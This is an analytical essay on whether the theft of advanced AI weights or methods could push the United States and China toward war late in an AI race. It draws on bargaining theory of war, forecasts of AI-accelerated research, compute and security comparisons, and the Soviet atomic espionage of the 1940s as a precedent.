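# Stolen AI Secrets and the Risk of War Late in an AI Race

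## How a stolen lead could lead to war

Analysts of AI and international security have argued that if one country stole a rival's most advanced AI, the theft could help start a war between them. They usually have in mind the United States and China, which lead AI development and both have nuclear weapons. No theft of AI technology has yet led to fighting between states. The analysts base their argument on theories of why states go to war, past cases in which a country lost or feared losing a technological lead, and forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do.

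### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the system performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model if they have enough suitable chips. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. Stolen weights give a thief one finished system immediately, while stolen methods still require the thief to train a model but can be reused for every later one. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

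A country's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. A lead of a few months hardly matters in most technologies, but it might in AI, because AI systems could speed up AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. AI research is itself cognitive work, so AGI might be able to do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could then help build better AI systems, which would be better still at building the next ones. Researchers call a rapid version of this loop an intelligence explosion.

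The loop could greatly widen a lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI systems begin doing research ten times as fast as people. In the next six months it makes five years' worth of progress at the old pace, while a rival that still relies on people makes six months' worth. If the rival steals the AI that does the research, it gets the tenfold speed too. The late stage of the race is the period when AI does much of AI research and this kind of calculation starts to apply. Progress has already been uneven on a smaller scale. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's published capability scores, finds a jump of about 8 points between two of the company's models released in February and April 2026, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months.

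### How near the late stage is

The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave METR's outside evaluators unusually deep access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, convert that into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. They now expect that at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the world's best human researchers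 and no AI. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the weights.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration of AI research is roughly double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work. In its stock-market filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

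It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Once that extra computing power is counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Nobody has yet built an AI that fully designs its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but says of such an AI, "We are not there yet." So the late stage has probably not begun in earnest, though forecasters who follow it closely now think it is months away.

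### From theft to war, step by step

The argument runs through six steps: theft, discovery, revised beliefs about the lead, pressure to act, a response, and a counter-response.

An undetected theft changes what the thief can do but gives the victim's government no new reason to act. It may still make war more likely later, because a state that has secretly caught up will bargain harder than its rival expects and cannot explain why without revealing the theft. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's forces were better than the Russians thought, but Japanese leaders could not simply announce this. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

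A government may not know for certain whether a rival has stolen AI secrets, or which ones. Investigators may find traces of a break-in without knowing what the intruders copied, or officials may first suspect a theft when a rival's new model looks too good to be its own work. They may also mistake a rival's own breakthrough for the result of theft. The later steps toward war would be much the same whether or not a theft occurred, because they depend on what the government's leaders believe.

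Those leaders then have to work out how much of their lead is gone, which requires knowing how long it was, and they have to care about losing it. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers, with no experience of superintelligence, will dismiss it as science fiction, which is one of their reasons to doubt that preventive war would follow. Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI in an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and that Donald Trump said a few days later that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The same survey gives the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not, so far, superintelligence. A government that expects useful AGI and nothing beyond it has much less reason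 to panic over a six-month lead.

If the leaders believe a great deal is at stake, they are under pressure to act quickly, because any response to the theft will work less well once the rival has the stolen system running or has trained its own with the stolen methods. Their possible responses range from sanctions and tighter security to cyber sabotage and air strikes on data centres, and most of these are not war. War starts only if they respond with force and the rival retaliates with force, which it can still choose not to do.

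This chain has five steps after the theft. Purely for illustration, if each step had an even chance of following from the one before, a theft would end in war about 3 per cent of the time.

### Four routes to conflict

The simplest route to war is for the victim to attack the data centres or power supply that the thief needs before the thief can use the stolen system. The victim would do this because it is still ahead but expects to lose its lead soon. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the analysts Burdette and Demelash judge war over AGI unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

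A state that is falling behind could also attack the leader. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the belief that drives calls for an American race to superintelligence, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The paper argues that this would require military capability to increase suddenly, since rivals can keep up with gradual gains. The new system would also have to undermine rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. But if these conditions hold and the rivals know it, they face a threat to their survival and have a motive to attack while they can. They might strike data centres and chip factories, by cyberattack or with conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

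A successful theft may reduce this second kind of danger. Katzke and Futerman allow that adversaries might not attack the leader if they thought they could still win the race, and stealing the leader's AI gives them that hope. So the theft may calm the thief while alarming the victim. A thief who fails, and then sees the leader tighten security and speed up, may be more dangerous than one who succeeds.

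A leader might also use its advantage before it fades to force a settlement of all its disputes with the other country, rather than to attack the stolen system. It can dictate terms this year but perhaps not next year, so it makes its demands now and threatens force. A leader that won't accept losing its advantage has a reason to act soon. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts are reassured by the thought that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived, but this is reassuring only if the leader would accept the loss.

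A race could also escalate an existing dispute into war, even if neither side would fight over AI itself. Taiwan is the usual example, because its status already divides Washington and Beijing and because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war, with automated systems shortening the time for decisions and each side unsure of the other's strength. A recent theft would add another grievance and another reason to assume the worst about the other side's moves. This route requires the fewest strong assumptions about AI, since it needs neither superintelligence nor a decisive advantage.

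### Why rational states might fight over it

On three of these routes somebody chooses war over a deal, which needs explaining because both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to the stronger state and 0.2 to the weaker one, so any peaceful split that gives the stronger between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to settle on such a split. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them, so the two may never agree on the odds. The second is the commitment problem, in which both governments can see a deal that beats war but at least one of them cannot credibly promise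 to keep it.

Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a prize that cannot be shared is not a separate explanation for war. People who write about an AI race often imply that its prize is of this kind, and Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is in that spirit. Two states that want an indivisible prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. They don't because the loser would have no reason to honour the draw, so this too is a commitment problem.

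The commitment problem is most severe when power is shifting. A rising state would like to promise that it will not use its future strength to force concessions from its rival, but everybody knows it will gain by doing so once it is strong enough. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now, in a preventive attack meant to stop its rival from becoming stronger later. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not expect the rival ever to invade. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power in this way, and no Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worth much once Russia had grown. This preventive motive made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself.

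A worked example in Powell's framework shows when the motive is strong enough. The victim of a theft would win a war now with probability 0.7. If it waits one period, while the thief puts the stolen system to use, its chance falls to 0.4 and stays there. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 of the prize per period, and the winner keeps the prize for good. Each side values each period at 0.9 of the one before, so the present period carries a tenth of the total weight and the future carries the rest.

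Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period to the victim. The most that the thief can offer instead is everything this period, worth 1, and after that as much as it can credibly promise. It will never settle for less than a later war would bring it, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. That leaves 0.5 for the victim: its own later chance of 0.4, plus the 0.1 that the thief saves by not fighting. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth

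0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.55.

War pays, by 0.6 to 0.55, although both sides know all the odds and both would be better off with an enforceable treaty.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the victim's later chance is 0.6 rather than 0.4, the deal is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.73, and the victim does better by keeping the peace. The victim breaks even at a later chance of about 0.46. If the chance still falls to 0.4 but each side would lose 0.5 by fighting, the deal is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.91, far more than the 0.2 from fighting now.

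The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the victim's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over three periods, a tenth at a time, instead of in one drop, the thief's own prospects in a war stay modest for longer. The thief can therefore credibly leave the victim the whole prize for three periods rather than one. The victim's best deal rises to about 0.64, which makes peace better for it than war. This is the formal reason why the late stage of an AI race is supposed to be dangerous, because stealing a system that speeds up research could cause in months a shift in power that would otherwise take years.

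The peaceful cases assume that the thief, once strong, leaves the victim all the savings from not fighting. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps those savings itself, so the victim's future share is only what a later war would bring it. If the victim's chance of winning that later war is 0.6, the value of the deal falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 it would get by fighting now. If war costs 0.5, a later war would be worth less than nothing to the victim, so it would have to accept a share of zero from the second period on. The deal would then be worth 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it would get by fighting now. Under these terms, peace is better for the victim in the original example only if war costs more than 0.6 of the prize per period. The objection from nuclear weapons is that the real cost is far higher.

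Fearon points to the old diplomatic practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, so that the balance held and nobody had cause to attack. A state that stole AI secrets could in principle do something similar by handing back what it took. But while a transfer of land is easy to check, the return of stolen secrets is nearly impossible to verify, because a government that returns or deletes the weights cannot prove that it kept no copy, and engineers cannot unlearn a method.

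*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, also argues that a state with a decisive advantage would not be bound by any promise it had made beforehand. States that break their word ordinarily lose trade and allies, but a state with such an advantage would by definition be beyond that punishment. The essay puts the chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage at more than half, and much of its pessimism depends on that guess. Advanced AI might also help make promises credible, for instance through reliable lie detection or systems built to refuse to help their own country subdue others, but neither exists in a form that a rival would trust.

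Writers on AI often call preventive attacks pre-emptive, but a state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other. In the model, no stable peace exists if striking first, rather than being struck, raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.2 in the example above. Powell links pre-emptive and preventive attacks by noting that a state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a large and sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that the pure case has ever occurred. Even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that they had to attack no matter what the other side offered. He thinks first-strike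 advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle. This fits the Taiwan route better than the others.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, both states know the odds exactly, agree on them, and act like single rational people. Fearon deliberately set aside irrationality and domestic politics, though he called them doubtless important. Misperception could start a war that would be irrational at the true odds, for instance if leaders mistook a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 for a fall to 0.4. It could also prevent a war that would be rational at the true odds. Domestic politics affects how leaders weigh war, since those who order one may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A president facing public anger over a theft might consider restraint more damaging than a strike.

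The model also assumes that fighting settles the matter. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not explain how a costly war solves the commitment problem that caused it. The objection is especially strong for AI. In the example the winner keeps the prize for good, but a victim that destroyed the thief's largest data centres would not destroy every copy of a file. It might have to fight again or keep bombing indefinitely, and the 0.6 that made war look attractive would be too high.

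The most important omission is probably uncertainty about who leads. Analysts can't count AI capability the way they count missiles. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run in it, and the most advanced models may stay inside the companies that build them for months. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, or that one could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems. After a theft, the victim would have to guess how large its lead had been, what the thief took and how quickly the thief could use it. An error in any of these guesses could move its estimated chance of winning later across the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 on which the example depends.

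## The claim that theft of an AI researcher would erase a national lead

The danger of a theft depends first on how much of a lead it would destroy. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, makes the boldest claim, that a theft at the wrong moment would cost the United States its whole lead over China. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and that American AI companies were guarding its secrets no better than ordinary start-ups guard theirs.

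### Aschenbrenner's argument

An adversary who copies a model's weights gets what the leader's money and talent produced without having either. In 2024, Aschenbrenner did not think this mattered much, because a stolen copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would have helped China little without the methods used to build it.

He worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could immediately use the stolen system for AI research, even if it had been far behind, and start its own intelligence explosion. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he wrote.

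He then argued that if a lead of a few months on superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage, China would have reason to go as fast as possible and skip safety precautions. The United States would have to do the same to avoid defeat. Even if it finished slightly ahead, it would have taken enormous risks with AI systems that it did not know how to control.

He cared so much about the length of the lead because a country one to two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the explosion to check that its AI was safe, or to give its leaders time to think. A lead of one to two months would be too short for such a pause.

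Aschenbrenner discussed the danger of war in his chapter on competition with China. Several countries would be racing towards superintelligence, and each would know that one of them might soon gain a permanent lead. He expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because each country would want to disable its rivals' data centres before those rivals developed something like an impenetrable missile defence. These would mostly be preventive attacks, in the terms of the previous section.

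This last step is weaker than the others. A country that is far behind may also believe it is running out of time to act, so a comfortable American lead could tempt China to strike too. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China a deal, promising to share the benefits and not to interfere in Chinese affairs. But a state about to gain a decisive advantage has trouble making such promises credible, which is the commitment problem again. A long lead would give more time for safety work, but it might not make war less likely.

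Aschenbrenner also warned that security good enough to stop a determined state takes years to build, and that AGI might arrive first. The leader would then have to either press ahead, knowing that China could steal whatever it built, or wait for the security work to finish and risk losing its lead through the delay.

### What stolen weights are worth

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that stolen weights give a thief a working system and can also reveal some of the methods behind it. But according to the report, effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year, so an ordinary stolen model would be well behind the best ones within a year. An automated AI researcher is different because it can work on its own replacement, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends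 heavily on when the theft happens. In late 2026, when AI speeds up research at a leading company perhaps 1.7-fold, the theft would speed up a thief's research by at most about that much, and by less if the thief's own AI systems already helped with research.

The file is also only part of a working research system. The software that lets a model use tools and run experiments is separate, and so are the developer's data and its records of what has already failed. An AI able to do research could presumably rebuild some of this for the thief, but nobody knows how long that would take. The example below shows how much the delay matters.

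### What stolen methods are worth

Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed protection more urgently than model weights, because companies were already discovering the methods behind AGI and would not have AGI weights for years. He estimated that "in a few years" an American lead in algorithms would be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

Those figures assume a long lead. By his own estimate, algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so a tenfold advantage equals roughly two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage roughly four, though he expected some further gains. The lead in late 2026 is much shorter. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If American algorithms are ahead by the same amount and improve threefold a year, stealing the secrets would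 be equivalent to having about twice as much computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated faster progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), about sixfold a year. At that rate, the theft would be equivalent to having between 2.4 and 3.8 times as much computing power, which is valuable but far less than a hundredfold gain.

Some methods keep their value much longer than any model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen it before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Other innovations give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them independently or better ones replace them.

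A stolen method's value may also depend on how much computing power the thief has. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. A thief who could only do small runs would gain little from these.

Sceptics of Aschenbrenner's argument sometimes point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by doing and can't easily write down. He replied that large training runs do require such skill but that Chinese engineers already had it, and that the secret part, such as a model's design or the right proportions of data and computing power, could be explained in an hour-long call. The RAND report partly supports him. It says some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak in a casual conversation, though others consist of tens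 of thousands of lines of code. It also says a stolen recipe is of little use without enough computing power, data and engineering talent. A thief without these might have to sell what it stole. China has all three to some degree, so tacit knowledge would probably delay it by weeks or months rather than stop it.

AI companies behave as if their methods are worth stealing. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted METR's assessment of the company's research speed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

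### Computing power after the theft

Stealing weights or methods does not give the thief more chips, which is the main reason to doubt that a theft would erase a lead.

Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much computing power for AI as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap between the largest sites is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

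China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. In a longer study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the necessary memory chips in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

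Renting computing power abroad is a bigger loophole. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says Chinese companies have remote access to foreign data centres equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But a government that discovered a theft would presumably try to cut off that access, and a thief might hesitate to run stolen weights on someone else's machines.

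A recent disclosure makes the shortage of chips look like less of an obstacle. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. On those assumptions, Horinger alone could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. China therefore already has enough chips to train a model of this class if it obtains Anthropic's methods. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worries that this undermines proposals to control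 AI by monitoring the biggest clusters. Kaplan's figure covers most of the models, not all, so the best may have needed more.

However, a single training run is a small part of research. Companies also run many experiments to find out what works, and each copy of an automated AI researcher needs chips to run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A thief with fewer chips than its victim could run fewer copies of the same AI researcher, and each copy could test fewer ideas.

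### A toy example

If the United States were 12 months ahead when China stole its automated AI researcher and all the methods behind it, the theft would bring the two countries level. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI. The gain is much less than 3.5-fold because research doesn't divide neatly into tasks that can run side by side.

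If the stolen system lets China make five months of progress, at the old human pace, in each calendar month, the United States makes 9.5. After one month the United States is 4.5 months of progress ahead, which China would need 0.9 months to cover at its new speed. The American lead, measured as the time China would need to catch up, therefore grows back by 0.9 months each month. This rate would be the same for any speed-up, not just a fivefold one, as long as the United States stayed 1.9 times as fast as China.

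Parrack's estimate roughly fits a rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The table applies that rule to two other cases. In one, each country pools all its computing power and the American advantage is ninefold. In the other, China pools its computing power but the United States divides its own equally among four companies that do not cooperate.

| Competitors | Computing advantage | Relative research speed | Lead after 2 months | Lead after 6 months | Time to regain 12 months |
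|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company on each side | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 months | 5.4 months | 13 months |
| Both countries pool | 9 | 3 | 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Only China pools | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 month | 3 months | 24 months |

So computing power restores a lead, but slowly compared with an intelligence explosion. If going from automated researchers to superintelligence took four months, the American company in the first row would get there with a lead of 3.6 months, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's short lead than to his long one.

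A month also brings more progress than it used to. In the first row, the United States would regain its old advantage in capability, 12 months' worth of human-paced progress, in less than three months. Its greatest loss from the theft is the much longer lead it would otherwise have built. If China had carried on with human researchers, after six months it would have been 63 months' worth of progress behind, which would take it more than five years to make up. With the stolen system, it is 5.4 months behind.

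Small changes to the example can change the lead considerably. Each month that China takes to get the stolen system working adds 1.9 months to the American lead, but if China could steal the latest version every three months, the lead would never exceed 2.7 months. The example probably overstates the American lead, since discoveries tend to become harder as a field advances and the follower has the easier ones left to make.

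Aschenbrenner's claim that the leader would have to abandon caution looks too strong on these numbers. The American company could match China's research speed with 29 per cent of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack uses the same reasoning to argue that the United States has room to slow down. But a government that believes the winner will dominate the world may not settle for matching its rival.

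### How well companies protect their weights

The standard scale for this comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, an earlier RAND report. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional attackers who take opportunities as they come.
- **SL3:** organised criminal groups and disloyal employees.
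- **SL4:** routine operations by the world's leading state hacking organisations.
- **SL5:** operations by those same organisations when the target is a top priority.

Aschenbrenner's scenario calls for SL5, because he expected AGI to become the first priority of every intelligence agency.

Companies do not publish audited security ratings, so outsiders estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, places the leading companies at roughly SL3. It also mentions that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, though using a model is different from copying its weights. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few might have begun work on SL4. Both estimates are well below SL5. A low rating shows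 that a capable state could probably steal the weights, but it does not show whether one has.

Some people are trying to close the gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 security requirements and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. Its target date for security against states is 2028 or 2029. Anthropic has promised in its safety policy to have protection against states by the time AI dramatically accelerates research. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on such policies, doubted that the company was on track.

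The standard's target date is a year or two later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that could replace the best human researchers, so Aschenbrenner's dilemma returns. If the United States stopped and waited while China carried on, the wait could be longer than its present lead in models. But if export controls hold, its lead in computing power would last longer, so waiting would do less harm than he feared.

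Methods are harder to protect than weights. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, few enough for the company to vet and monitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that dividing up knowledge is the central defence, but say that many techniques can't be used until a wide group of engineers knows them. At the highest levels of security, dividing up knowledge would mean isolated buildings and limits on travel and conversation, and some of these measures might require government help. Aschenbrenner accepted that such measures would slow research, but argued that an American lead growing at 90 per cent speed was better than none, which holds if the measures keep the secrets from getting out.

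### His predictions so far

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and public evidence can't settle whether he was right, since a successful theft of methods might leave no visible trace. He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. A lead of six to nine months fits his fear of leaks, but distillation or good Chinese research could also explain it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the leading American models with about a tenth of the computing power, and the RAND report attributes this at least partly to algorithmic innovation.

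He was right that security would not be ready. In 2024 he noted that Google DeepMind rated its own protection at the lowest level of a five-level scale. Companies have improved since then, but none has publicly shown that it could stop a determined state.

His forecast about hardware looks wrong so far. He thought that electricity and construction, rather than chips, would limit the largest clusters, and that China might therefore outbuild the United States. China has the electricity but lacks the chips, and its largest sites are a small fraction of the size of America's. He was writing about clusters planned for the end of the decade, so this could still change. It is also too early to judge his forecast of AGI around 2027.

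### Does the argument help to create the race?

Aschenbrenner wrote to persuade Americans that they had to win, and one reply is that such writing helps create the race it describes. He took comfort in believing that Chinese leaders had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and so were not spying on AI companies as hard as they could. But a widely read argument that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone else gives them a reason to spy harder. He also said that the United States should use its lead to enforce rules on the rest of the world. Katzke and Futerman's analysis implies that a Chinese leader who believed all this would have a motive to steal American AI or attack the data centres that run it.

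Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to recognize the importance of AI anyway, as AI began to automate software engineering and companies reached valuations of trillions of dollars. That seems right, and his essays probably made little difference to when it happened. They could have more influence on how governments respond. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also fear falling a few months behind.

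Events in 2026 suggest that governments and companies can be alarmed without concluding that they must race. Two signs are the warning in *Qiushi* and Trump's talk of joint guardrails, and Parrack notes that the heads of several leading American AI companies have called for slower development. But these are only statements, and neither government has had to honour them while believing it could gain a decisive lead.

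## Soviet atomic spying and the bomb test of 1949

The closest precedent for the theft that Aschenbrenner feared is the Soviet Union's theft of atomic bomb secrets in the 1940s. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American one. Soviet spies had shortened the American monopoly, and some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build a large arsenal.

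### What the spies passed on

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme in which Britain and Canada were partners, built two kinds of atomic bomb. Both relied on an explosive chain reaction in uranium or plutonium. The simpler kind fired one piece of highly enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another. Plutonium was easier to produce, but it gives off stray neutrons that would start the reaction too early in a bomb of this type, causing it to lose most of its explosive force. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, solved this with implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium very quickly from all sides.

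Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Fuchs told Soviet scientists about the stray neutrons, which were new to them because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

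Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, may have been the first to tell the Soviets about implosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, two journalists who investigated the case concluded that Hall gave a friend a written description of implosion in late 1944, and that the friend took it to a Soviet officer in New York. Haynes and Klehr (2017), historians of Soviet espionage, write that Fuchs, Hall and the technician David Greenglass also passed on methods of enriching uranium and plans for production plants. Historians did not identify a fourth spy in the project, Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, 2019).

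### How Soviet scientists used the secrets

Soviet leaders were slow to act on the intelligence their spies gathered. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources, and the German army was advancing on Moscow. Stalin approved a small research programme in 1942. He did not turn it into a crash programme until 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

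Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, could not tell most of his colleagues about the stolen documents, so he proposed promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work. This earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, did see some of the material. He told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that the sketches came without all the calculations, so his team redid the American ones to rule out disinformation. They had their own design but built the American one first, because they knew it worked and Stalin was in a hurry.

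Stolen secrets misled Soviet scientists working on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for it, and in 1948 Soviet officials set up two groups to study it but gave his information to only one. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, produced the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists worked in vain until early 1954 on the American concept Fuchs had described. The Americans had already found that it would not work.

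### How much time the theft saved

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, puts the best estimates for a Soviet bomb without spying at 1951 or 1952, which would mean that spying saved roughly one and a half to three years. Khariton, who was proud of his team's own work, said it saved two or three. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said between one and two years in a 1950 interview, reported in the newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, while Haynes and Klehr say the spies together saved several years. About two years is a reasonable middle figure.

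Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in 1951, which Khariton said was much smaller than the copy and twice as powerful. This is a partial check on these estimates, since it suggests they could have built a bomb without the American design by about then. It is only partial because building the copy had taught them a good deal, but had also taken time they could have spent on their own bomb.

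The stolen design saved less time than it might have because the main obstacle was getting uranium and making plutonium. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough uranium. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Most of the uranium for the early programme came from mines in Eastern Europe, where about 200,000 of the programme's more than 600,000 workers were mining by 1951. Engineers also had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year. The test came twenty months after the government's original target date, even though the Soviets had the American design. A country that stole AI methods but didn't have enough chips would have a similar problem.

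The theft was also useful only because Soviet physics was already strong. In 1941, before the German invasion stopped their work, Khariton and a colleague calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Scientists capable of that could understand what the spies sent them and spot errors in it.

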